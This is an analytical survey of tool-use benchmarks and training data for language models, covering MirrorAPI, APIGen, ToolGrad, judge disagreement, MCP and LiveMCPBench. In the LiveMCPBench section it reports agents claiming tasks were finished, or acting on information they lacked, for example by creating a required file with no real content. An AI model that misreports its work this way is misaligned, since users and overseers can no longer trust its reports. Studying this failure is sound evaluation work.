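To train the reasoning mode, Guo and colleagues gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview the documentation, the request and the real response, and asked it to explain how the API worked in no more than 300 words without revealing the response. They mixed 44,440 of these explained examples with the 95,272 ordinary training pairs.

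The documentation for List Languages doesn't name any languages. A simulator trained on TTSKraken's responses may be able to recall the list, but any other simulator has to guess.

### Familiar and unfamiliar APIs

Guo and colleagues tested MirrorAPI on 300 successful calls to APIs in its training data, split equally into three groups by how many training examples the API had. They also tested it on 200 successful and 100 failed calls to 49 APIs that were not in the training data. They compared simulated and real responses using BLEU, a machine translation measure that scores the overlap in short word sequences between two texts from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also rated from 1 to 10 how well each response fitted the documentation and the request.

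| Test calls | BLEU: GPT-4o | BLEU: o1-preview | BLEU: MirrorAPI | Rating: GPT-4o | Rating: o1-preview | Rating: MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen APIs, many examples | 10.0 | 12.1 | 74.2 | 4.58 | 6.11 | 8.76 |
| Seen APIs, some examples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 80.0 | 4.76 | 5.47 | 8.63 |
| Seen APIs, few examples | 14.8 | 15.9 | 86.3 | 3.92 | 4.11 | 8.74 |
| Unseen APIs, successful calls | 13.4 | 19.2 | 35.6 | 5.93 | 7.67 | 6.86 |
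| Unseen APIs, failed calls | 10.7 | 8.4 | 89.9 | 2.06 | 1.81 | 8.28 |

These are MirrorAPI's scores in its default direct mode. The model closely imitates APIs from its training data, but its BLEU score falls to 35.6 on successful calls to new APIs. GPT-4o scored 13.4 on those calls, though o1-preview got a higher rating than MirrorAPI without any training on API calls. MirrorAPI's skill is therefore largely knowledge of particular services. The APIs with the fewest examples had the highest BLEU scores, perhaps because many of them, like List Languages, return much the same thing every time.

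The pattern reverses for failed calls, where MirrorAPI's BLEU score is 89.9 on APIs it had never seen. Error messages are usually short, and many providers probably word them alike. GPT-4o's rating of 2.06 may be partly due to its instructions. MirrorAPI's direct-mode prompt still says to leave the error field empty, and if GPT-4o had the same prompt, that instruction would have encouraged it to invent a successful response. GPT-4o's rating rose only to 3.72 when it reasoned about the API first, so MirrorAPI seems to have learned something from training on real failures that prompting did not provide.

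Including o1-preview's explanations in the training data made little difference. On successful calls to unseen APIs, MirrorAPI's rating was 6.86 with them and 6.70 without them. Its rating fell to 6.26 when Guo and colleagues also left out the pairs GPT-4o had invented.

### A comparison with live services

A simulator's responses could be worded differently from the real API's and still be just as useful to the model being tested, so Guo and colleagues compared simulated and live services on whole tasks. They could not use StableToolBench's tasks because many of the necessary APIs had disappeared. Instead, GPT-4o wrote new tasks for APIs that still worked, and Guo and colleagues ran two models on these tasks using the live APIs. They discarded every task in which an API failed, which left 158.

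GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA then attempted the 158 tasks, using both linear runs and DFSDT, in three environments: the live APIs, a simulation by prompted GPT-4o and a simulation by MirrorAPI. Guo and colleagues measured the solvable pass rate and a new score, final answer completeness, which comes from a small trained judge that sees only the request and the final answer. With MirrorAPI, the scores were close to those with live APIs for every model and method. With GPT-4o as the simulator, they were much lower. The chart of these results doesn't give exact figures.

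This seems to conflict with StableToolBench's human comparison, where annotators often couldn't tell simulated responses from real ones. But the annotators judged only whether single responses were plausible, and a plausible response can still lack the detail a model needs for its next step. The simulators also differed, since StableToolBench's GPT-4 Turbo had real examples to imitate when the cache contained any. Guo and colleagues don't explain why the models did worse with GPT-4o's responses.

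The 158 tasks favour MirrorAPI in one respect, because they use APIs that worked at the time, so most of those APIs were probably in its training data. With so few tasks, chance can move a score by up to eight points either way.

### The vanishing gain from search

Guo and colleagues trained MirrorAPI further on about 110,500 calls from StableToolBench's cache to produce MirrorAPI-Cache, a version for the benchmark's own 765 tasks. On 200 other cached calls, MirrorAPI-Cache had a BLEU score of 84.9, compared with 27.1 for the general version. The researchers then used it as the environment for all the tasks, and GPT-4o judged the pass rate.

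| Model | Pass rate, linear | Pass rate, DFSDT | Completeness, linear | Completeness, DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 22.8% | 22.9% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.9% | 26.4% | 39.6% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 30.9% | 44.3% | 45.3% |

DFSDT had beaten the linear run for every model in the earlier StableToolBench tests, but here it made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues suggest that fewer APIs fail in the simulated environment, so backing up to try another helps less. GPT-4o's pass rate fell 1.1 points with DFSDT, but this may be an arithmetic error, because its pass rates on the six groups of tasks average 32.3%, not the reported 30.9%.

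That can't be the whole explanation. They also had GPT-4o re-mark runs that Qin and colleagues had released, in which the models called live APIs and many calls failed. ToolLLaMA's pass rate was 8.4% with a linear run and 8.2% with DFSDT, while GPT-4's was 14.3% and 18.5%. DFSDT had raised pass rates far more under Qin and colleagues' lenient scoring, so the scoring seems to matter as well as the number of failed calls.

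How much DFSDT helps may also depend on the strength of the model. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models StableToolBench's tasks and let them search for APIs as they worked. DFSDT raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-4B from 30.9% to 47.7%, but GPT-4.1 scored 52.3% with it and 53.0% without. In *MIRROR* (2025), a paper on planning with several agents, DFSDT raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on StableToolBench from 43.9% to 61.5%. But strength alone doesn't explain why ToolLLaMA, a weak model, gained nothing from DFSDT with MirrorAPI-Cache.

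An experiment could test Guo and colleagues' explanation by running the same models in MirrorAPI-Cache with 0%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the APIs returning errors, using only tasks that an alternative API could still solve. The judge would stay the same, and repeated linear runs would get as many queries as DFSDT. If fewer failures are the reason, DFSDT's lead should grow with the share of broken APIs. If the lead stays near zero even at 50%, the judge or the models are more likely to be responsible.

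### What MirrorAPI leaves out

MirrorAPI still invents facts, especially about services it has never seen, and the scoring doesn't detect this. The instructions for the completeness score say to assume that an answer's information is accurate unless it contains a severe factual error. Like the prompted simulator, MirrorAPI handles each call without a record of earlier ones.

MirrorAPI also imitates each service as it was when crawled. If a provider later renames a field or shuts down, MirrorAPI still returns the old response. A model that does well may therefore be using a version of the service that no longer exists.

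Guo and colleagues acknowledge that MirrorAPI does not simulate connection failures, although users could add them through the prompt or by hand. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such failures by replacing the result of a model's first call with an error, such as a timeout, a rate limit or malformed JSON. Models got credit if they then made the right call. Accuracy across 21 models fell by roughly 30%.

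The wording of errors is also hard to simulate. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded uses of the real tools. Simulators built from documentation alone returned generic errors instead of the server's own codes. Simulators built after exploring the real tools' behaviour gave responses about three times as similar to the real ones, which supports MirrorAPI's use of recorded calls.

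### Training agents on simulated tools

Guo and colleagues suggested that MirrorAPI could help train tool-using models but did not test this. Other groups have used simulators for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This can take millions of tool calls, and live services are usually too slow and expensive for that.

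Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTM*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter simulator on more than 20,000 tools. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, had OpenAI's o4-mini simulate office software such as calendars and email. Both groups trained some agents on simulated tools and others on the real ones, then tested them all on the real ones, which for the office tasks were the benchmark's own software.

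| Test | Trained on real tools | Trained on simulated tools |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| Document retrieval, a tool new to the simulator | 41.7 | 34.1 at its peak |
| Office tasks using two apps | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| Office tasks using three apps | 28.6 | 34.5 |

For web search, training on simulated tools worked almost as well as training on real ones and took about a sixth of the time per step. However, the simulator had the correct answer to each question and built its search results around it, so this method requires knowing the answer in advance. *ZeroSearch* (2025) also replaces the search engine with a language model during training. According to *Democratizing Tool Learning* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents trained that way with a 7-billion-parameter simulator did about as well as those trained with real search, and a 14-billion-parameter simulator could give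 better results.

The agent improved for about 40 steps on the retrieval tool, which was unlike anything in the simulator's training data, and then its performance collapsed. Ren and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors. An agent trained for 30 steps with the simulator and then 70 with the real tool matched one trained entirely on the real tool.

The simulator may have helped in the office tasks because it was less realistic. The benchmark's software returns short, fixed error messages, while o4-mini's messages described the problem, such as a meeting overlapping with a lunch break, so the agents could learn more from each mistake. The two-app scores are consistent with 33 and 31 successes on 51 tasks, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

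Two later projects used ToolBench's material. In one, Tang, Huang and colleagues took its API descriptions and used Qwen3-8B to generate the tasks, users, responses and rewards. Training another copy of Qwen3-8B in this environment raised its score on multi-turn tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard from 39.9% to 46.4%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on only some tests. These benchmarks run in controlled environments, so the gains don't show how well the models would work with live RapidAPI services.

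Yue and colleagues built a simulator that is closer to MirrorAPI. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 241,949 recorded calls, 105,877 of them from ToolBench, and added rules that reject invalid requests and inject occasional rate limits and network failures. They first trained Qwen3-4B on worked examples, which raised its success rate on StableToolBench's tasks from 22.1% to 31.9%. Reinforcement learning in the simulator then raised it to 49.7%. They tested the model on the benchmark's own APIs, not the training simulator, but don't specify whether the responses were live or cached.

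Some studies can't test transfer. *PhGPO* (2026), for example, uses a language model to invent the tool results in both training and testing. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested transfer directly on a small scale by replacing one simulated distance calculator with a live driving-distance service from the Chinese map company Amap. Models retrained with the live service still had the same weaknesses when they met errors, empty results or changed tool descriptions.

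## APIGen and ToolGrad: later training sets made from ToolBench's APIs

Simulators kept ToolBench's test tasks usable after its endpoints began to fail. Other researchers kept only the API documentation and made new training examples from it. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) ran every call that a model generated and discarded the examples that failed. *ToolGrad* (Zhou and colleagues) assembled a set of working calls before writing each request.

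### The fifth of the collection that APIGen kept

Liu, Hoang and colleagues at Salesforce kept 3,539 of ToolBench's 16,464 APIs. They removed those with badly parsed documentation, tested the rest with sample parameters and through the StableToolBench server, dropped any that timed out or returned errors, and rewrote unusable descriptions.

Liu, Hoang and colleagues also dropped every API that takes no parameters, because calling one would be too easy. An API like TTSKraken's List Languages would have been removed even if it worked, so 3,539 is not a count of the endpoints still running in 2024. The figure may also include dead APIs, because StableToolBench's server can invent responses for them and they don't specify whether they switched that feature off.

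APIGen merged ToolBench's 49 categories into 21 because some overlapped, such as Finance and Financial. It then added 134 Python functions, for a total of 3,673 APIs.

### One example through the three checks

APIGen gives a language model the documentation for one or more APIs, along with a few sample requests and answers, and has it write new pairs of requests and calls. One of the published examples is, in outline:

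```
request    What is the weather in Palo Alto?
function   weather_api.get_current_weather
             location   text, required
             units      text, optional
call       weather_api.get_current_weather
             location = "Palo Alto"
             units    = "Celsius"
```

This is the sort of short, ordinary request that ToolBench's rules excluded.

The format check is a program that confirms that the model's output is valid JSON with a request and an answer, that the function is one of those supplied, and that `location` and `units` are among that function's parameters. A call with a `city` parameter would fail.

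The execution check sends the call and fails the example if the API times out, rejects a value or returns another error. Liu, Hoang and colleagues don't show the response to this call, but suppose it gives 18 degrees and clear skies.

For the semantic check, a second language model reads the request, the function descriptions, the call and the response. It rejects the example if the call doesn't fit the request, the number of calls is wrong or the response is irrelevant. It should also catch an error message that arrived with a success code. If the user asked about Palo Alto and Paris but the first model wrote only one call, the example would pass the first two checks and fail this one.

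The Palo Alto example should pass all three checks, even though the user never mentioned Celsius and someone asking about a Californian city might prefer Fahrenheit. Examples that pass join the pool of samples for later prompts.

### What each check removed

Liu, Hoang and colleagues had four open models write 40,000 examples each.

| Model writing the examples | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantic check | Passed |
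|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 (34%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 (38%) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 (66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 (84%) |

The second row adds up to only 39,000, so one of its figures is probably off by 1,000.

Execution failures account for just over half of all rejections. Because the APIs had already passed a test, most of these failures probably came from bad calls, such as ones with a missing parameter or an impossible value. A call that runs can still be the wrong one, and of the examples that executed successfully, the semantic check rejected 6% of DeepSeek-V2-Chat's and 34% of Mixtral 8x7B's.

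The released dataset contains about 60,000 examples, all from the two stronger models. Three people inspected 600 of them and found minor problems in 28, or 4.7%. Iskander and colleagues' checker had found at least one error in 84% of ToolBench's examples. That checker was stricter, and ToolBench's multi-step examples offer more chances for error, but the checking method alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

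### The xLAM models

Liu, Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned two small DeepSeek-Coder models on the data and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which then had 2,000 test cases. These are some of the overall scores on 15 June 2024:

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Claude 3 Opus | 87.7% |
| 6 | xLAM-7B | 85.7% |
| 11 | GPT-4o | 82.9% |
| 24 | xLAM-1B | 74.4% |
| 25 | Claude 3 Haiku | 74.3% |
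| 33 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.9% |
| 45 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B, before this training | 40.4% |

The rise from 40.4% to 85.7% is large for a 7-billion-parameter model, but Liu, Hoang and colleagues had modelled their data on this test. They took their four types of request from the leaderboard's categories, which cover one or several functions and one or several calls, and added Python functions because the leaderboard uses them. The leaderboard also has a category in which the right answer is to make no call, so they made 8,000 examples of this kind by removing a necessary tool or parameter.

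APIGen also reports a separate experiment in adding back training examples that had failed its execution and semantic checks. Scores fell despite the larger training set, especially for the smaller model.

The examples are also simpler than ToolBench's because each ends once the model has written its calls. API responses serve only to filter the examples, so the data doesn't train a model to read a response and choose what to do next.

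### How ToolGrad builds a chain before the request

ToolGrad builds each example over ten rounds:

```
start with no calls
repeat 10 times:
    draw 50 APIs at random
    a model proposes up to 3 that could extend the calls so far
    an agent tries out each proposal and reports on it
    a model picks the best successful call, or none
    add it to an existing chain, or start a new one
    a model rewrites the request and the answer to fit
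```

ToolGrad is named by analogy with training a neural network, where a gradient shows how to change the model at each step. In ToolGrad, a model's choice of API takes the place of the gradient, and no gradient is calculated.

Building the chain of API calls before the request makes the request solvable, but not necessarily natural. One sample in Zhou and colleagues' prompts starts from two calls, one for the weather in Tokyo and one to convert 5,000 yen into dollars. The matching request comes from someone who is travelling to Tokyo next month and wants to know the current weather and what the yen are worth. The calls can answer both questions, but today's weather is of little use for a trip next month.

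Zhou and colleagues compared the cost with that of ToolBench's search.

| | ToolBench's search | ToolGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced an example | 63.8% | 100% |
| Tool calls in a finished example | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Calls to the language model per attempt | 64.5 | 45.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 34.3 | Under 30 |

Including failed attempts, ToolBench's search needed about 31 model calls for each tool call that reached the dataset, and ToolGrad needed about 7.5. The "under 30" figure is less certain because it is based on the assumption that three agents each make one call per round for ten rounds, but the agents are prompted to try again with different inputs when a call fails.

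The two pass rates also measure different things. In ToolBench, a judge decided whether an answer solved an existing request. In ToolGrad, an attempt passes if it produces a request, some calls and an answer. Zhou and colleagues don't describe a later check, like APIGen's, that the request matches the calls. The 100% therefore shows that the process rarely breaks down, which matters for cost, but it doesn't measure the quality of the examples.

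### What models learned from ToolGrad

Zhou and colleagues trained three Llama models on 5,000 ToolGrad examples and compared them with the same models trained on ToolBench. On ToolBench's I3 requests, the ToolGrad version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.3 out of 100, while the ToolBench version scored 21.3 in a linear run and 23.9 with DFSDT. The smaller ToolGrad models also beat their ToolBench counterparts with DFSDT, by one or two points.

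ToolGrad's models lead only narrowly, but they wrote all their calls in one step, while DFSDT averaged 31 steps. They also took less compute to train. The largest ToolBench model took 370 GPU-hours, while the largest ToolGrad model took less than three GPU-hours on slower chips.

The baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Zhou and colleagues list about 197,000 ToolBench training examples and say that these include failed searches. That is the number of requests before Qin and colleagues discarded the unsolved ones. Iskander and colleagues' results suggest that training on a filtered subset would have produced better models.

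GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 26.4 when it had to write every call at once and 38.6 with DFSDT, which let it read responses and backtrack. With DFSDT, it did much better than any of the small models trained on either dataset.

ToolGrad's format gives models no practice at that. A chain may contain a call that needs an ID from an earlier response, but the student has to predict all the calls before seeing any response. The prompt for writing user requests solves this by requiring each request to include exact values from the calls' inputs, including IDs. The later call then no longer depends on the earlier response, which removes what made the chain difficult.

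In a September 2026 summary for Google Research, Zhou and Du report that training on a much smaller set of 500 examples raised Gemma 3 12B, an open model, to 83.1 on the Berkeley leaderboard. Averaging the leaderboard's two sections gives a score of 76.8 before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.8.

### Did live APIs answer ToolGrad's calls?

Zhou and colleagues give two sizes for their API library. For the 5,000-example dataset, GPT-4o mini removed poorly documented APIs, which left 8,691. An appendix describes a different filter. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first removed poorly documented APIs, and an agent then had up to ten attempts to get a successful response from each remaining API. This left 15,368, or 93% of ToolBench's collection.

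Neither the paper nor the Google Research summary identifies the server that answered these calls. The paper mentions network timeouts and a limit of ten seconds per call, which is consistent with live services, though a simulator can also time out.

ToolGrad counts 15,368 APIs as usable, even after removing some for poor documentation, which is strong evidence that it did not rely on live services alone. Guo and colleagues' 2024 scan found only 7,311 working APIs. That was an undercount, and an agent with ten attempts would find more. But even if every API in the scan worked except the 583 that were "not found" and the 1,058 that refused ToolBench's key, only 14,823 would be left.

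Stored or simulated responses therefore probably account for at least part of the difference. If so, "usable" means that something returned a plausible reply, and a chain that "works" may pass an invented ID from one call to the next. The figure should not count as evidence that ToolBench's endpoints are working again.

### ToolBench scores in 2026

Researchers in 2026 still use ToolBench as a source of APIs, as training data and as a test, but they don't run or score the test in the same way.

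Huang and colleagues tested ToolOmni, their 4-billion-parameter model, on StableToolBench's 765 solvable tasks. Their environment answers each call with a recorded real response if it has one and otherwise uses MirrorAPI, so the model makes no live calls. They report the solvable pass rate, and name the judge as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-5 Mini in another.

Liu, Peng and colleagues used ToolEval's pass rate to test ToolGate, which checks conditions before and after each call. They don't name the judge or the server, or give the number of requests. They describe their evaluation environment as largely static, without the delays and rate limits of real services, which suggests stored or simulated responses, but they ran the actual tools for the newer benchmark MCP-Universe.

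Zhou and colleagues created their own scale. The judge splits each request into parts, rates the information retrieved for each part from 0 to 100, and averages the ratings. The judge is not given the final answer. A failed attempt at a part can still earn 25 points.

The best I3 results from the three projects look like this:

| System | I3 score | What the score measures | Source of responses |
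|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOmni, finding its own APIs | 45.1% | Solvable pass rate, 61 tasks | Recordings, then MirrorAPI |
| GPT-5.2 with ToolGate | 91.8% | ToolEval pass rate | Not stated |
| GPT-4.1 with DFSDT, in the ToolGrad paper | 38.6 | Average rating out of 100 | Not stated |

GPT-5.2 is a far stronger model than the other two, but this table can't show by how much, because scores from different tests aren't comparable even when the model, method and judge are the same. With GPT-4o as both model and judge, DFSDT scored 54.9% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 30.9% in Guo and colleagues'.

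Huang and colleagues measured how much the judge alone matters by scoring the same systems with three of them. These are solvable pass rates:

| Judge | ToolOmni | ChatGPT | ToolLLaMA, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.08% | 41.68% | 42.22% |
| Gemini 3 | 31.95% | 32.18% | 30.28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.15% | 54.60% | 53.00% |

They conclude that ToolOmni ranks first with every judge, but it is level with ChatGPT when Gemini 3 is the judge. Its lead is largest with Qwen2.5-32B, which Huang and colleagues had used to vet ToolOmni's training examples. ToolOmni may have learned to give the kind of answer that this judge rates highly.

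Comparisons are therefore reasonably safe only within one paper, between systems tested with the same server, tasks and judge. They are safer if a second judge ranks the systems in the same order.

### Execution checks and variety

ToolBench had two selling points: it had many APIs, and its calls really ran. For making training data, later work supports running the calls more strongly than having many APIs. Liu, Hoang and colleagues got their results with about a fifth of the APIs, and their models' scores fell when they added the failed examples back to the training data. At six calls each, Zhou and colleagues' 500 examples would contain only about 3,000 calls, so most of their 15,368 APIs can't have appeared in the training data.

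Checking results also helps while a model is working on a task. In ToolGate, removing the check on each API's response cut DeepSeek V3.2's pass rate on I3 from 85.3% to 70.8%. Removing the check before each call cut it only to 78.4%. Many of the responses that ToolGate rejected on MCP-Universe were empty, which checking only status codes would miss.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. In the first stage of ToolOmni's training, they deliberately included faulty solution paths, about 30% of the total, to help the model tell good calls from bad, but they didn't test the model without them. They were stricter in the second stage, letting the model attempt a task only if it had already found all the reference APIs. Without that rule, its pass rate fell from 52.5% to 38.5%.

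None of these experiments varied the number of APIs while keeping the checks the same, so API variety may matter more than the results suggest, and it clearly matters for testing search.

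## LiveMCPBench: whether a standard protocol solves the problem

RapidAPI gave researchers a single key and a single catalogue, but each API provider chose its own parameter names, error messages, documentation style and way of splitting long results into pages. One weather service might require coordinates and another a city name. Every benchmark team therefore wrote its own converter to turn the listings into function descriptions, and the converters failed. In Guo and colleagues' scan of ToolBench, parsing errors made calls to 4,247 APIs fail, though many of those APIs may have been working.

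OpenAPI specifications, which RestGPT relied on, solve part of this problem. But a provider has to write the specification, and someone else has to write the program that turns it into functions and web requests. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whoever wants to offer a tool to models writes a program called an MCP server, which describes the tool and handles calls to it in a standard format. Any application that supports MCP can then use the tool.

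### One call through MCP

Suppose someone has written an MCP server for OpenWeather's data. The application that runs the model contains a client, which exchanges messages with the server. In outline, with invented names:

```
client to server   tools/list
server to client   name          current_weather
                   description   Current conditions at a location
                   inputSchema   latitude    number, required
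                                 longitude   number, required
                                 units       text, optional

client to server   tools/call
                   name          current_weather
                   arguments     latitude = 51.508
                                 longitude = -0.126
server to client   result        Light rain, 18.9 degrees
                   (or an error)
```

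The client requests the list of tools from the server and passes their descriptions to the model in the same form as any other function descriptions. When the model writes a call, the client forwards it to the server, which adds the API key, sends an ordinary web request to OpenWeather and turns the reply into a result. MCP covers this exchange between the application and the tool, while function calling covers the exchange between the model and the application.

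The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an older convention for calling functions in another program. Each request has an ID, and the reply repeats the ID and contains either a result or an error. Over the web, a call is a POST request. An example in MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* searches a list of issues for the word "crash", and its headers give the method, the tool name and the protocol version.

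MCP fixes the layout of these messages but leaves most of their content to whoever writes the server. One weather server can call a parameter `city` while another calls it `location`, and the two can report an outage in different words. MCP also has no standard yet for some common needs. In November 2026, its maintainers wrote on the official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that developers whose tools send or receive files had to invent their own conventions. The maintainers were drafting an extension that would let the client send a file straight to its destination, so that the model would not have to read it.

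### Versions and governance

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026; Model Context Protocol, *One Year of MCP*, 2025). By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

A group called the Core Maintainers helps decide which proposals enter the specification. A proposal needs a sponsor, which can be the Core Maintainers or one of the project's Working Groups. The project names each version by its date. The current one, 2026-07-28, is the fifth. The maintainers have scheduled the next for 30 March 2027 and another every six months after that.

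Before the July version, clients and servers opened with a handshake and could keep a session going. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now carries its own protocol version, and a server that needs to keep information between calls issues a handle, a kind of reference number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call. Benchmarks will probably contain more dependent calls as a result, since the model has to copy the handle correctly. Calls should also be easier to record and replay, because no request relies on a hidden session. But because the protocol has changed this much in under two years, a benchmark also has to fix the protocol version it uses.

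### From 5,588 servers to 70

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a large collection of real MCP servers. The benchmark dates from August 2025, and a later revision includes results for 12 models.

LiveMCPBench started with 5,588 server configurations from mcp.so, a public marketplace. It excluded every server that needed an API key or an account with another company, as most MCP servers do, and then removed poor implementations after checking the rest by hand. This left 70 servers, about 1.3% of the original set, with 527 tools. The paper doesn't report how many servers each step removed, so the 1.3% can't be read as a failure rate like the one from Guo and colleagues' scan.

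The tools include web search, news, stock prices, maps, charts, and programs that read and write Word and Excel files. Mo and colleagues packaged the servers in a Docker container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. They checked that no tool returned canned or simulated responses, and tools that need online data fetch it live.

Removing servers that need keys makes the benchmark easy to install, but it also removes many of the services people connect to a model at work. A server for a private calendar, inbox or company database needs a key that identifies whose data to open. ToolBench had the same gap because it relied on a single RapidAPI key.

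### Ninety-five tasks without fixed answers

Three computer science students proposed 300 tasks, and three others checked them and cut the number to 95. The tasks cover office work, daily life, leisure, finance, travel and shopping. Each had to reflect a realistic need, depend on current information and require more than one tool. The proposers completed each task themselves, using a total of 150 of the 527 tools. ToolBench worked in the reverse order, starting from the APIs.

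One task is to write a PDF report, with a word cloud, on what people are currently reading on WeChat Reading, a Chinese e-book service, and save it under a given name in a given folder. The proposer's solution fetched the current rankings, drew the word cloud, created a Word document, wrote the text and converted the document to PDF.

The correct content for this report keeps changing, so Mo and colleagues stored no answer. Each task instead has a list of key points, the steps or conditions that matter for success. DeepSeek-V3, the default judge, receives the task, the key points, the full record of tool calls, the tools' descriptions and the final response, and returns "success" or "failure". It is instructed to fail any answer that relies on the model's own memory where the model should have used a tool. Unlike ToolEval, LiveMCPBench gives no credit for giving up.

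The human key points for the WeChat report describe one route to the answer, including the Word document, so a judge using them might fail a run that produced the PDF directly. DeepSeek-V3's key points for the same task name only the requirements, such as the title, the folder and the word cloud. This difference may be why most of the judges that Mo and colleagues tried agreed with people more often when they used key points written by a model. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 was an exception and made the best use of the human key points.

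### Finding a tool among 527

The model being tested can't see all 527 tools. It gets only two functions, one that searches the collection and one that runs a tool the search has found. To search, it describes the kind of server and the kind of tool it needs. The search program compares these with descriptions of the real servers and tools using embeddings, and ranks the candidates by this formula:

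```
score = (server match × tool match) × the larger of the two
```

A tool's score is the product of its server match and tool match, multiplied by the larger of the two. A tool with a server match of 0.8 and a tool match of 0.5 scores 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32, while one with matches of 0.6 and 0.7 scores 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.29. The first ranks higher because the formula rewards one strong match, so a tool with a vague description can still appear in the results if it belongs to the right server. The model receives the top five tools, calls one or searches again, and continues in a single sequence of steps until it answers.

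### Scores and a generous judge

Mo and colleagues scored every run twice, with DeepSeek-V3 and then with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. These are eight of the 12 models:

| Model | Success, DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Success, Qwen2.5-72B as judge | Different tools used per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.9% | 77.9% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.5% | 64.2% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 51.6% | 1.8 |
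| Qwen3-235B | 48.4% | 40.0% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 31.6% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 29.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.9% | 27.4% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.5% | 25.3% | 1.2 |

Changing the judge hardly affects the ranking, but it does change the scores. GPT-4.1 mini scored 12.6 points lower with the second judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored only one point lower. With 95 tasks, chance alone can move a score by eight to ten points either way, so Claude Sonnet 4's lead over GPT-5 is too large to put down to chance, but its lead over Claude Opus 4 could be due to chance.

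Mo and colleagues conclude that models do better when they actively combine tools. The tasks were written to need more than one tool, so a model that averages a single tool per task must often have stopped too early. Making more calls did not always help, though. GPT-5 averaged 7.2 tool calls per task, more than either Claude model, but fewer than two different tools, so many of the calls were probably repeat attempts.

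People also graded the two Claude models' runs. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with them on 81.1% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 78.9% of the two models' runs combined. Mo and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of the judge's passes that were right with the share of real successes it passed. The agreement rates and F1 scores are enough to work out how many runs people accepted.

| Model | Passed by the judge | Passed by people |
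|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 of 95 (78.9%) | 67 of 95 (70.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67 of 95 (70.5%) | 63 of 95 (66.3%) |

The judge passed more runs than human markers did for both models, and under human marking the gap between the models shrinks from eight tasks to four. The 81.1% agreement is also weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than it seems, because a judge that passed every one of Claude Sonnet 4's runs would have agreed with people 70.5% of the time.

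In 45% of the judge's mistakes, the model wrongly treated a task as finished, or acted as if it had information it lacked, and the judge accepted this. In one case, the model created the required file without obtaining the information that was supposed to go in it, and the judge passed the run because the file existed. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, reads only the record of calls and can't open the file, whereas Agent-Diff compares the database before and after a task. Mo and colleagues also found invented content in 9% of 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4, but they argue that this rarely distorts the scores, since the judge caught eight of the 11 cases where the invented content led to an error.

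### Why the runs failed

The annotators gave each failed run by the two Claude models one main cause. The percentages match the 60 runs that people had failed.

| Cause | Share of failures | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| The search returned the wrong tools | 50.0% | The model wanted to convert a YouTube video to MP3, but the right tool's description mentions extracting "audio tracks" |
| The model called the right tool wrongly | 18.3% | It wrote the parameter "path name" instead of `path` |
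| Other | 18.3% | A news tool timed out, and the model abandoned the task |
| The model searched for the wrong thing | 13.3% | It looked for one tool to both summarise the news and make a PDF |

MCP puts every tool's description in the same place, but server developers still word the descriptions themselves. An embedding search therefore has to connect "MP3" with "audio tracks", much as ToolBench's retriever had to match requests to RapidAPI's listings.

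Returning more tools per search did not solve this problem. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 64.2% when the search returned one tool and 78.9% when it returned either five or ten. Changing the embedding model made no significant difference. Mo and colleagues take this as evidence that the search method itself is the bottleneck, since the collection contains suitable tools that the search fails to find.

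The parameter mistakes are harder to explain, because MCP gives the model a schema with the exact parameter names. A clear format reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may copy the names more reliably.

### Does MCP overcome API instability?

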